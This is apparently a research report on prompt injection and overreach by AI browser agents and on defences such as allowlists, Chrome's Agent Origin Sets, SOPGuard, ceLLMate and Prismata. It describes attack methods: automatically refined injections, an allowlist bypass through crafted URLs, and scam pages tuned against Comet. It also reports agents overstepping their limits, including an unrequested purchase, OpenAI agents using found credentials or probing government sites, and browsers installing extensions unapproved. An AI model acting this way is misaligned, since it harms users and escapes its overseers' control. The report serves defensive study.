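Some products changed while Roesner and Kohlbrenner were testing them. Gemini could not type into pages in their early experiments, but it could after Google released auto browse in late January. ChatGPT without Agent Mode sometimes included framed content in its summaries at first, but later stopped.

The safer products can change too. Copilot did well because it could not act on pages, but the Edge agent that Forever Security attacked in September 2026 had a separate mode for acting. The earlier result is therefore not evidence that this agent is safe.

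A refusal in one of these tests is weaker evidence than a success. An agent that follows an instruction in 30% of attempts will still refuse it three times in a row with probability 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 34%, and an auditor who stops there will record that the agent refuses the instruction. This problem does not apply when the code makes the action impossible, as with frames in Firefox's AI Mode.

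Better attacks can also considerably raise the violation rate that an audit measures. Wang and colleagues first wrote their injections by hand, then had one model rewrite them repeatedly while another scored how well each version worked. For BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, the average violation rate rose from 20% to 54% on Reddit and from 3% to 49% for data from a staff portal. With only the handwritten injections, a reader might have concluded that the agent was nearly safe in the staff portal case.

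Chen and colleagues tested Comet and Atlas only with the handwritten injections, because rewriting the injections over many rounds would have taken too much manual work. They developed their attacks against a stand-in agent and then used them on the others, so an attacker who practised on the real target might do better. The measured rates are best treated as lower bounds on a determined attacker's success rate against those versions in those tasks. How often users lose data also depends on how many pages contain an attack, so the rates are not lower bounds on that.

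Rates from different audits are also hard to compare. *Harness Matters* (2026), a study of how the harness affects security, says earlier research is fragmented and its findings are often tied to particular agents. The 66% for Atlas in SOPBench and the 55.7% for Google's kit in DTap come from different tasks, attacks and definitions of success, so they can't be used to rank the two. Repeating one audit after each update would be more useful. Roesner and Kohlbrenner have published their prompts and test pages, and anyone with two web domains can rerun them.

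## What has been observed outside the laboratory

Audits measure how often an agent obeys planted instructions, but the risk to users also depends on how often their agents encounter such instructions. Searches of live websites have found thousands of pages with instructions for AI systems. Most are meant to spoil an AI system's output or keep the system away from the site's content, and hardly any are meant to obtain private data. The best-documented thefts from people who use AI in their browsers involve malicious extensions, which don't need to mislead an agent.

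### Instructions planted on live websites

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They checked the matches, largely by hand, because the phrases also appear in tutorials and news articles about the attack. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages searched, or about one page in 124,000. The affected pages came from 285 of the 24.8 million hosts.

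Adding pages from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. These pages don't help estimate how common injections are, because the researchers retrieved only pages that already matched a phrase.

| Apparent aim | Typical instruction | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | Return random numbers or endless text | 8,894 | 1,864 |
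| Protect content | Do not reuse personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI visitors | Include a particular word in a reply or form | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Drop the current task and do something else | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, site or person | Write only positive reviews | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets | 13 | 10 |

Some injections have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total. Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine targeted the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, and four targeted other secrets.

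Website operators wrote about 80% of the injections, while comments and similar user contributions accounted for 1.4%. About two-thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then, long before OpenAI launched Atlas. The main targets were crawlers that collect text. Many of these instructions would never reach a browser agent, because more than half were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page, which neither a screenshot nor an accessibility snapshot includes.

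Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl, using Gemini to sort the matches and people to review the results. It found pranks and attempts to manipulate search results or deter AI agents. A few injections were written to steal data or delete files, but these mostly looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw little sign of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the increase could be only a few pages.

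Unit 42 at Palo Alto Networks found cases that look more like crime. One page advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Other pages contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. A browser agent logged in to a payment service might be able to carry out such an instruction, which would be privilege escalation beyond policy.

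Unauthorised transactions made up 6.2% of the aims in Unit 42's data, but Unit 42 doesn't report how many pages that represents. It also rates severity by the action requested, so a hidden instruction to delete a database counts as critical even if no AI system that reads the page has one.

Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten examples from live sites, whose aims include financial fraud and the theft of API keys, the credentials that programs use to access online services. Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all searched for familiar phrases, a method that would probably miss the injections that Shapira and colleagues disguised as helpful guidance for the task.

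Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, including the emails, calendar invitations and direct messages used in many demonstrated attacks. The searches therefore provide good evidence that crude attacks on browser agents are rare on public pages, but little evidence about targeted attacks.

### Whether any agent obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues, Google, and Unit 42 report no confirmed case in which a deployed agent followed one of these instructions and harmed its user. Unit 42 notes that it knows of no confirmed success against a working ad-review system.

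To estimate the risk, Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of the collected injections to 13 models in four page formats and asked for a summary of each page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest for plain text, at 3.9%, because this format removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. The rate was 1.1% for snapshots of the rendered page, which are closer to what many browser agents read. In six runs, the model followed the injection even though it had recognised it.

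Wang and colleagues measured far higher leak rates on Atlas and Comet, but with different models and tasks. Another difference that probably matters is that the agent had to read their injections to do its job, whereas many of the collected instructions are unrelated to the page or the task. The 1.6% describes the crude injections now on the web and shouldn't be used to predict how often an attacker who prepares for a particular agent will succeed.

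### Malicious extensions

The evidence of actual theft by browser extensions is firmer. Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025), in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, examined 5,551 extensions released between January 1 and September 15, 2025 with AI-related words in their names or descriptions. They checked each publisher's record, searched the code for disguised or risky functions, and monitored network traffic for contact with suspicious domains. Human reviewers then confirmed the suspected malicious extensions.

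The study found 154 previously unreported malicious extensions, or 2.8% of its sample. The true share could be higher, because this figure leaves out extensions that others had already exposed and any that the method missed. Adding 187 extensions from earlier public reports brought the total to 341, of which 29 posed as generative AI tools. The paper at one point counts all 29 as its own discoveries, but its list includes many that other researchers had disclosed.

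One fake Perplexity extension sent each prompt to an attacker's server, then forwarded the user to the real Perplexity, so the user received a normal answer. A DeepSeek imitation was harmless in its first two versions and became malicious through an update. Other extensions were used for older kinds of fraud. One, a fake photo editor, belonged to a campaign of at least 68 extensions that earned commissions by tricking people into downloading another browser.

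The line between a malicious extension and an intrusive one is not always clear. Supersonic AI, an email assistant with 26 users, sent messages, including one with a login code, to its operator's server as soon as the user opened them. A legitimate assistant might also upload an email to summarise it, so calling this theft depends partly on a judgement about the operator.

Microsoft investigated a much larger case, in which browser extensions that impersonated AI assistants had about 900,000 reported installs. It found the extensions active in more than 20,000 enterprise tenants, the separate accounts that organisations hold with Microsoft. They recorded nearly every web address the user visited and parts of conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, then uploaded this data at regular intervals. Users could turn the collection off, but later updates turned it back on.

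The extensions exfiltrated real users' data directly from the browser, without using an agent, although a hostile extension may also be able to send commands to an agent.

Microsoft also saw agentic browsers download these extensions automatically, without the user's explicit approval. Microsoft suggests that the extensions' convincing names and descriptions led the browsers to do this. This is rare field evidence that an agent can bring a hostile extension into the browser, a risk that researchers had mostly inferred from product design.

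Microsoft doesn't name the browsers, count the cases or describe what the users had asked for. The request matters because an agent that chose the wrong extension when asked for an AI sidebar made a smaller error than one that downloaded an extension unprompted. Browser code would address both errors if it required the user to approve every installation through a prompt the agent cannot operate.

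### Agents that overreached without an attacker

In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, he had requested only a price comparison, but the agent bought eggs in a grocery order costing $31.43.

Fowler had given Operator his logins for grocery delivery services, which also gave it access to the credit cards saved there. The agent started on Mercato, ran into a minimum order, and switched to Instacart on its own. Fowler had walked away from his computer and learned of the purchase from his credit card app, according to his account in the AI Incident Database.

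Willison notes that OpenAI hosted Operator's browser, but the agent had the same authority over Fowler's shopping accounts as an agent in his own browser would have. The purchase was privilege escalation without an attacker. OpenAI's safeguards required Operator to ask before buying anything. OpenAI told Fowler that the agent occasionally failed to ask, and promised to better detect when the model should. That would still leave the decision partly to the model. A harness-level block on the purchase button, like the one OpenAI later built into Atlas, would have stopped an agent that failed to ask.

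A more serious set of cases involved agents that were not acting for a user in that user's browser. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing a review of internet use "during training and evaluation".

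One AI agent retrieved Census Bureau data with developer credentials it had found online, according to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*. The data was public, but this was not the intended way to access it. The AI research laboratory Transluce also found evidence that an agent, apparently from OpenAI, had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI maintains that none of the incidents was a breach, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*.

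The agents that Transluce examined were often answering ordinary research questions, and some tried other approaches when the usual one failed. These cases are relevant because a browser agent might do the same while it has access to the user's accounts, but they don't show how often agents do this in products people use.

### Why there are few confirmed losses

Researchers have demonstrated many more attacks than anyone has confirmed in the field. Zenity alone found more than 20 security issues in products from five vendors, according to Gulf News. Yet none of the investigations described here confirms that a criminal has used planted text to steal from a browser agent's user. Low use of these agents, poor detection and weak incentives for attackers could each contribute to this gap.

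The evidence that few people use browser agents is indirect and includes the limited launch of auto browse and the withdrawal of Atlas. The instructions on live websites mostly target crawlers, which suggests few people are writing them for browser agents. Low use would make mass attacks less profitable, but a criminal could still target one wealthy user or a company.

Incidents may go undetected because an agent's actions look to a website like the user's own. A bank investigating a fraudulent payment may have no reason to ask whether an agent made it, and the user may not know that one did. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) tries to distinguish agents by the traces they leave in encrypted connections, web requests and page interactions. Even a perfect method of this kind would show only that an agent acted, not whether its user wanted the action.

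Incidents can take months to come to light. One of OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government portal for health statistics in June 2026, and The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reports that OpenAI informed the authorities only on September 10. Some of that delay may have been in disclosure rather than detection, since Altman admitted that OpenAI had not reported some incidents as quickly as it would have liked.

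Makers of browser agents can find attacks more easily than websites can, because many of them process the agent's page interactions on their own servers. Google's published search covered public web pages, not sessions of its own agent. Counts of attacks found in those sessions would help show whether attacks are rare or merely unnoticed.

The evidence for weak incentives among attackers is stronger, at least on the public web. Google argues that attackers used to consider injection difficult and that compromised AI systems often could not carry out harmful actions reliably. The crude injections on live sites fit that explanation. So does criminals' success with extensions, which can collect private conversations without manipulating a model.

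These incentives could change quickly. The Hacker News' *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Guardio intercepted Comet's running commentary on what looked suspicious. Guardio used it to rewrite a scam page automatically, and in less than four minutes Comet stopped flagging the page. Because all Comet users rely on the same agent, a scammer could tune one page in private and then use it against all of them. Google also expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents grow more capable and automation makes attacks cheaper.

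## Controls that limit which sites the agent may read and act on

A limit on which sites the agent may use can still work after a page has misled the planner, because the harness enforces it by comparing addresses, not by interpreting the page's content. It is also suited to stopping the demonstrated attacks, since most of them sent the agent to sites unrelated to the user's task.

Limiting an agent to certain sites is difficult because useful tasks often involve several. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported that one of Google's examples at the launch of auto browse was opening various airline and hotel websites to compare prices.

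### Fixed allowlists

The harness lets the agent open only the sites on an allowlist. The user, an administrator or the agent's developer writes the list before the agent reads any page, so injected text cannot influence it. Vardanyan gives the example of an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce, a sales platform. If the harness limits the agent's network access to Salesforce and the site that holds the records, no instruction on a page can send it to an attacker's server.

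Vardanyan goes further and recommends replacing the general-purpose agent with several narrow ones, such as a LinkedIn researcher that can reach LinkedIn and public search but not email. Vardanyan bases this advice on running a commercial agent, not on a test that attacked both designs. Trail of Bits similarly suggests giving the agent a separate tool for each service, such as one that works only with Gmail, but concedes that this could take dozens of tools and would leave the agent poorly equipped for uncommon services.

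The developer also has to decide which requests the list covers. If it covers only the planner's command to open an address, a link or redirect can still take the agent to an unapproved site. Applying it to every request will break many ordinary pages, because shops load images and scripts from other companies' servers. A workable compromise is to check every page and frame that opens, whatever caused it to open, but let approved pages load the images they use. This would still stop the agent from leaking data by opening an address on an attacker's server.

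### How Browser Use misread addresses

An allowlist also fails if the harness and the browser parse the same address differently. The open-source agent Browser Use lets developers set an allowlist, allowed_domains. Mudryi and colleagues read the code of version 0.1.44 and found a way to bypass the allowlist.

The code took the part of the address that identifies the server and removed any port number by keeping only the text before the first colon. It then approved the address if the remaining text matched a domain on the list or a subdomain of one.

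However, a web address can also contain a username and password, separated by a colon, before the real host. An attacker could put an approved domain where the username belongs. The code would check the username against the list and approve the visit, but the browser would connect to the real host. In the researchers' example, the list allowed only example.com, but the address led to a service on the user's machine.

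The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-47241 in a public database of software flaws. That entry, GitLab's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), describes the same decoy, and the developers fixed the error in version 0.1.45. The severity ratings differ. Mudryi and colleagues rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical) because it defeated the only site restriction in the package. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it at 4.0 (medium). One possible reason for the difference is that the flaw does no harm until something makes the agent open a crafted address. Mudryi and colleagues assume that prompt injection can do this, which is reasonable for an agent that reads untrusted pages.

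The old code had two other weaknesses that an attacker could exploit without a decoy. It approved every address if the developer left the list empty. It also accepted any subdomain of an approved domain, including invented ones like those Trail of Bits used to leak data through domain name lookups.

Like Perplexity's block on local files, the check examined the text of an address when it should have examined the destination. A harness can avoid this by having the browser report which host it is about to contact, then checking that host against the list.

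### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

A fixed list of allowed sites is of little use when nobody knows at the start which sites a task will need. Google's Agent Origin Sets design for Chrome, which Parker described in December 2025, builds the list during the task. Each session has a set of read-only origins, whose content the planner may receive, and a set of read-writable origins, where the agent may also click and type. Data from any readable page can therefore pass only to the read-writable origins.

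When the planner proposes a site that is not yet in the readable set, a gating function checks whether the site is relevant to the user's task, and Chrome starts the navigation only if the site passes. The same check applies when a page moves to a new origin by itself, so it could have caught the redirect in LayerX's puzzle attack, which took agents from the attacker's page to GitHub.

A planner could still leak a stolen password by putting it in an address on a read-only site. Chrome's design therefore includes a deterministic control that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones, which would exclude an address containing the user's password. The control does not cover text the agent types into a search box on a writable site, so the second leak Trail of Bits demonstrated, through Google searches, could still work if Google were writable.

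Chrome also leaves a frame, such as an advertisement, out of what it sends to the model if the frame's origin is not in the readable set. Any instructions in that frame never reach the planner, but hostile text in the main page, such as a product review, still reaches it.

The gating function is a variant of the model that reviews Chrome's proposed actions. It receives no web content, so a page cannot inject instructions into it directly. But it evaluates proposals from a planner that has read the page. During a search for laptops, a misled planner might propose an attacker's site whose domain name was chosen to sound like a laptop shop. Code enforces the two sets, but a model determines what goes into them. Against the worst-case adversary, the design confines the agent to sites that the gate would accept for that task, which is much better than no limit but weaker than a list the user wrote.

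Parker says Google's initial version tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the rules affected real tasks before tightening them. It could therefore limit where the agent acted, but it had no separate set for limiting what the agent read. In an audit that began the following month, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome read frames from any origin, which fits Parker's account.

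It is unclear how much has changed since. *Future Mode Part 2*, a Google post from August (Berschadski, 2026), says that Chrome limits the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task". It doesn't mention separate sets of origins for reading and writing, or say whether Chrome now hides irrelevant frames.

In Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, site-policy code checks a tab against a set of allowed origins before the agent acts on it, so the browser enforces this limit outside the planner. By June 2026, Chromium's data for each task included the writable origins added during the task. Chromium's list of optional features had a switch for confirming visits to new origins and a trial mode that asks a server to validate the visit but only logs the answer, so the check would block nothing. The source code does not show which switches Google has turned on for users.

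The evidence suggests that limits on where the agent acts work, but it does not confirm that limits on what it reads do. Repeating Roesner and Kohlbrenner's frame test on the current version would be one way to investigate further.

Berschadski also says that companies using Chrome Enterprise can apply an employee's access restrictions to the employee's agent. These restrictions would not have prevented the demonstrated attacks, which used accounts the victim was entitled to use.

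### Trail of Bits' rule for the whole conversation

Trail of Bits proposes a rule that needs neither a list nor a gating model. The harness records the origin of every page and attachment that enters the chat, and treats each file as an origin of its own. The next request then depends on what the record contains:

- With no origin in the chat, the agent may contact any site.
- With one origin, it may contact only that origin.
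- With several origins, it may contact none.

The harness allows the agent to contact an origin only if the chat contains no text from any other origin. The rule is this strict because, once several sites have contributed text, nobody can tell which of them influenced the planner's next proposal. A web search brings in text from many sites at once, and Trail of Bits would allow one only when the chat contains no text from any origin yet.

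This rule holds up best against the worst-case adversary. Whatever the planner proposes after reading a hostile page, it can contact only the site that page came from. If the chat also contains a private page from another site, the planner cannot contact any site, so the usual theft fails at the last step, when the private data would be sent to the attacker. The harness does not have to recognise an attack or decide whether a site is relevant.

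Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term direction that needs further research, and it reports no implementation or test. As a short-term alternative, it suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies. This keeps the agent from accessing private accounts, but the user has to log in again whenever a task needs one.

### SOPGuard

SOPGuard, the defence that Wang and colleagues published with their benchmark, makes a similar comparison but checks only the text the agent is about to write, not the whole chat. The agent can read many sites freely. When it tries to enter text on a page, SOPGuard checks which origins the text came from. If any of them differs from the page's origin, SOPGuard pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

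SOPGuard keeps a database alongside the agent's history. Each entry holds a piece of data, the origins it came from and the earlier entries it depends on. Ordinary code labels whatever the agent reads with the current page's origin. Labelling data that the agent has reworked, such as an average of prices from two shops, is harder. After each response, SOPGuard prompts the agent's own model to list the new data in the response and the earlier entries the response used. The new data inherits the labels of all those entries.

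Wang and colleagues considered attaching every origin in the history to everything the agent writes. This would need no model, but it would raise many false alarms. For example, a user who had read email earlier would see a warning when the agent filled in an unrelated form. They compared the models' origin labels with human ones, using a score that divides the number of origins in both sets by the number in either. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 scored at least 0.955 with data from up to ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate.

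In the BrowserOS browser, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on SOPBench to zero, both with planted instructions and in the frame test where no attacker was present. Across four sets of ordinary tasks and three models, scores changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. The extra model calls also cost money, but Wang and colleagues do not say how much.

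Wang and colleagues count a transfer that the user approves as authorised, so the zero shows that SOPGuard intervened before the leaks in the benchmark, but not that a busy user would refuse the transfers.

SOPGuard also relies on the planner, the component it is meant to contain. An attacker who controls the planner's answers can make it label stolen data as coming from the page it is about to write on, and SOPGuard will not prompt the user. Wang and colleagues tested such attacks on 100 cases and found that handwritten ones had almost no effect, while automatically refined ones raised the violation rate slightly and needed many more attempts. These results are encouraging for current models, but SOPGuard offers no guarantee against a worst-case adversary. Labelling everything with every origin, an alternative that Wang and colleagues rejected, would remove this weakness and come close to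 Trail of Bits' rule.

SOPGuard labels only the data that the agent reads from pages, so a card number that the user typed into the request has no origin label, and the agent could enter it on any site without a warning. The check runs when the agent uses writing tools, and the paper's examples are tools for filling in and typing text. If opening a web address does not count as writing, the check would miss the most common method of theft in the demonstrated attacks. It is also unclear how SOPGuard handles frames, because the paper describes labelling data with the current page's origin but does not explain how framed content gets a different label.

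### Comparing laptops in a notes site

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the prices of three laptops at three shops and put them in a table on a notes site, where the user is logged in.

A fixed allowlist handles this well if the user can name the four sites. The agent can search each shop and fill in the table, though it cannot follow a link to a better offer at a shop that isn't on the list. But the list lets the agent read and write on all four sites, so a review containing injected instructions at one shop could make it copy the user's other notes into that shop's public question box.

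Agent Origin Sets could prevent this by making the shops read-only and the notes site writable. The agent could then move prices into the notes but could not move notes into a shop. This works only if the agent can reach the prices through known addresses. If it has to type in a shop's search box or click a filter, the gate must make that shop writable, which removes the protection there. Chrome's first version had only the writable set, so it could not make a shop read-only.

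Under Trail of Bits' rule, the agent cannot open the second shop's site. The first shop's page adds that shop's origin to the chat, and the agent may then contact only that shop. Starting with a web search is worse, because the results count as several origins and the agent cannot open any of them. The user could run a separate chat for each shop and copy the prices across by hand, but would lose most of the benefit of using an agent.

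SOPGuard lets the agent read all three shops but prompts the user for approval before the agent writes the table, because the prices come from other origins. One prompt is a minor interruption if the agent enters the whole table at once, but filling it in cell by cell could produce a prompt for each price. Copying a model number from one shop into another shop's search box might also trigger a prompt. SOPGuard compares exact origins, so even moving text between two subdomains of the same shop would count as a transfer.

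A list of four named sites is the simplest adequate control for this task, and separate rights for reading and writing would improve it. Trail of Bits' rule suits work on a single sensitive site, such as a bank, where the agent doesn't need to visit any other site.

### What remains in the shop example

In the earlier shop example, the user asked the agent to order headphones, and a hostile review led the planner to try four things. The table shows the results of the first three under each site rule alone, without the confirmations that Chrome adds for sensitive actions.

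| What the planner tries | Allowlist with only the shop | Agent Origin Sets | Trail of Bits' rule | SOPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post the saved address in a public reply | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed without asking |
| Open the user's mail | Blocked | Blocked if the gate judges it irrelevant | Blocked | Allowed |
| Change the shop password | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed without asking |

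SOPGuard controls where data goes, not what the agent reads, so it does not stop the agent from visiting the mailbox. It would ask for permission only before the agent typed a message's contents into the shop's page, and by then the planner would already have read the message.

The other two attempts succeed under every rule because they never leave the shop's site. SOPGuard does not request approval for either one, since the saved address and the new password supplied in the review both have the shop's origin.

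The fourth attempt, adding the mail site to the agent's permitted list, is extension tampering and falls largely outside these rules.

Some of the demonstrated attacks would also still work because an attacker can complete them within one permitted site. Trail of Bits' rule would stop its Instagram attack from sending messages to an outside server, but not from sending them to the attacker through Instagram's chat. A site rule that allowed Amazon would have let Atlas ask the shopping assistant Rufus to place an order.

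The problem is worse on sites that host pages for many people. Google serves users' documents and forms from the same origin, docs.google.com. If an attacker used a form to request text from the user's private document, all four rules would treat the transfer as a move within one site, and SOPGuard would not prompt the user. To distinguish the document from the form, a harness would need information about who can read each page, which the origin does not contain.

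## Controls that limit the actions a task may use

A limit on sites cannot stop a misled agent from changing a password on a site that the task requires. The harness also has to limit what the agent does there. This is fairly easy when the agent's tools have specific names. If an email agent calls send_email with a recipient, the harness can check the recipient against the policy. This is harder for a browser agent, which mostly clicks and types, because the same click command can open a message or delete it.

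The harness has to work out what each click will do, and the obvious evidence is the page, which an attacker may partly control. LayerX's extension misled Claude by relabelling a Share button. Screen positions are also unreliable. *ceLLMate* gives the example of a rule that permits clicks only at the coordinates (246, 1023), which is meaningless because another site or screen may have a different button there. The page may also change between the check and the click.

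To write a policy for a page, a defence must separate the site's own structure from untrusted content, but reading the page to do so exposes the defence to the attacker's text. Villa and colleagues call this the "web entanglement problem".

### Checking the web request

*ceLLMate* checks the web request that a click produces instead of interpreting the page. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, requests to add a login key to the user's account go to one particular address, whatever the button's label or position. An attacker therefore can't evade the check by disguising the button.

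The harness looks up what each request does in an "agent sitemap", a file in which the site's operator lists the requests that matter for security and names the action each one performs. For Amazon, the actions could include ViewCart, UpdateCart and PlaceOrder. The operator or another trusted author then writes policies using these actions, such as allowing a task to view the cart or to place an order up to a certain amount.

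A request alone is sometimes not enough to enforce a spending limit. Amazon's cart total appears on the checkout page, so the *ceLLMate* extension reads it there and stores it until the agent places the order. If the agent changes the quantity and orders immediately, the stored total may be out of date, so the prototype slows down rapid actions. A per-order limit of $50 would still allow two $49 orders, so a policy can also limit the number of orders.

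A language model chooses the policies before the agent starts. It first identifies the sites named in the user's request, then selects the smallest set of policies for each one. A request to "purchase a coffee maker" gets no permissions, because it doesn't name a shop. Requiring users to name sites makes the agent less convenient, but it gives them a list of sites that is fixed in advance.

In a test with 209 shopping, travel and software tasks, three models each selected exactly the right policies at least 94% of the time in every category. They were less reliable when they also had to fill in limits, getting both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time on 32 such shopping tasks. One model, asked to put a sofa costing less than $300 on a new wishlist, instead chose permission to add it to the shopping cart. The user can correct such errors in the confirmation dialog, but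 *ceLLMate* does not test whether users notice them.

Planted text in WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on web agents, succeeded less than 17% of the time against every model tried, so a defence could do well merely because the attacks were weak. For a stricter test of enforcement, *ceLLMate* used 12 scripts that attempted the attackers' goals directly on GitLab, as if the planner were fully compromised. The scripts tried to delete projects, create access tokens and add the attacker as a collaborator. The policy allowed only reading and writing GitLab issues, which are reports of bugs or requested changes, and the system blocked all 12 scripts.

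This is good evidence that the enforcement code works against a worst-case adversary, but it covers only one site and two user tasks, and the policy forbade every action the scripts attempted. The paper also doesn't measure how many ordinary tasks an agent completes under these policies, so their effect on usefulness is unknown. The checks add little time. A series of 11 page visits took 7.25% longer with 100 sitemap entries and 15% longer with 300, and the agent's model calls would usually take much longer than the checks.

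The main weakness is that someone has to write and maintain a sitemap for every site. The researchers wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab functions. If an operator omits or misdescribes an action, the control does not protect against misuse of that action. Iqbal doubts that sites will do this work, since they have adopted even established security mechanisms slowly and incompletely. *ceLLMate* makes a similar point about a rival approach, in which sites would offer structured tools to agents, noting that most websites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. The objection is weaker for sitemaps, because outsiders could write them for popular sites, much as volunteers maintain the filter lists for ad blockers. Less popular sites would probably still have no sitemap.

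A sitemap could help prevent purchases like the one Atlas made through Amazon's assistant, Rufus. If Amazon's sitemap listed messages to Rufus as a separate action, the harness could block them all without interpreting them. This would work only if the messages travel as ordinary web requests, because *ceLLMate* does not control traffic over WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates.

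### Judging a button by its place on the page

Prismata needs no help from website operators. It relies on the tree structure of a web page, in which each element sits inside another. For instance, a password button might be inside a settings panel, which is inside the account section. Villa and colleagues call the chain of elements from the top of the tree to the button its critical path.

For each button, link or form field, a language model called the action gate decides whether the user's task needs that element. The model receives the task and the element's critical path, but nothing else from the page. A hostile product review is normally not on the path to the password button, so it cannot influence the decision about that button.

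Untrusted text sometimes lies on the path. For example, a button for messaging another user may sit inside a profile section that contains text the other user wrote. Prismata handles this with a second check based on the Biba integrity model, a 1977 design for keeping less trusted data from corrupting more trusted data. An AI model works down the path one level at a time and labels each element as the work of the site's developer, a user, a hosted party such as a marketplace seller, or an outside party such as an advertiser. It must assign each label before it receives the next level.

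Untrusted content on a page often comes after a cue, such as the heading "Reviews" or a developer's internal name like "review-card". When the model finds such a cue, it labels the whole region as untrusted without reading further. No element can receive a more trusted label than its parent, so hostile text inside a review cannot be labeled as trusted as the site's own menu.

Another model receives only the task and identifies which kinds of content the task requires. Ordinary code then removes unneeded content from what the planner reads and disables any element the planner may read but not use. When the planner proposes a click, the code checks the target element against the same permissions and rejects the click if they don't allow it. If the two checks on an element give different results, the stricter result applies.

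Villa and colleagues examined 5,664 saved pages to see how often real pages meet these conditions, and found 90,408 pieces of untrusted content. The table shows how many fell into each of three cases.

| Position of the untrusted text | What protects the decision | Share of untrusted items |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the path to any usable element | The action gate never reads it | 98.8% |
| On such a path, after a cue | The second check restricts the region before reading the text | 1.1% |
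| On such a path, with no earlier cue | Nothing keeps the text from the models | 0.1% |

In total, 1.2% of the items lay on the path to something the agent could click or fill in. Only 94 items had no earlier cue, and 79 of those led to ordinary links. If sites follow the convention that opening a link changes nothing, those 79 are harmless and 15 items remain, or 0.017% of the total.

Attackers choose where to put their text, so the 0.1% is not the chance that an attack succeeds. An attacker who finds an unprotected position on a popular site can use it every time. But text in that position can affect only decisions about elements below it, so the attacker needs an unprotected position directly above the button for the harmful action. Language models labelled the pages for this survey, so the percentages depend on the same kind of judgement that Prismata uses.

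Villa and colleagues then tested Prismata on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, with pop-ups designed to lure the agent into clicking. Some offered a shortcut, some claimed that the task was complete, and others told the agent to ignore its instructions. Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. In a small test on 20 tasks, it also blocked all the pop-ups in attacks adapted to the defence. Those attacks succeeded 65% to 100% of the time without Prismata.

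These results mainly show that Prismata can hide or disable a hostile pop-up. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the pop-up, even if no further harm followed. There is less evidence that the action gate stops an agent from misusing a site's own functions. The most direct test used a WASP attack that tries to change the user's email address, but the attack succeeded only once even without Prismata, so there was little for the defence to prevent.

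Without any attack, the agent completed 29.9% of tasks on its own and 26.6% with Prismata, a loss of 3.3 percentage points, or about 11% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The low baseline also makes Prismata's effect on task completion uncertain. When an agent fails a task for other reasons, it is unclear whether Prismata would have disabled a button that the task needed. A more capable agent would reach more of those buttons, so its loss could be larger or smaller.

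Villa and colleagues checked the labels by comparing the models' decisions with an expert's on 20 pages. For each of the six models, the expert also allowed more than 93% of the elements that the model allowed. The most restrictive model reached almost 99%, but it withheld about 17% of the elements that the expert would have allowed. These averages weight all elements equally, although wrongly allowing a password button is far worse than wrongly allowing a menu.

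This labelling adds time and cost. On the 20 tasks, model requests took about two and a half times as long in total with Prismata as without it. The cost rose by 47%, even though Prismata saved its decisions and reused them on similar pages.

### What an element can do and who put it there

Iqbal objects that Prismata can miss third-party content with no identifying cue, such as a button that an advertiser's script writes into the main page. Such elements matter because many of them are interactive. On the 1,270 pages Iqbal collected, the browser's standard attribution missed more than 90% of the third-party elements that accept text or submit forms.

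Iqbal's own defence, INTACT, records which script created or changed each element as the page loads. If it cannot identify the script, it treats the change as untrusted. It also uses 76 rules based on web standards to record what each element can do. For example, a link can open another page, but a plain paragraph cannot. Further rules adjust for the element's surroundings, so text inside a link becomes clickable and a disabled button loses all its functions. The rules ignore the element's wording, so the harness rejects a click on a plain paragraph even if its text describes it as a checkout button.

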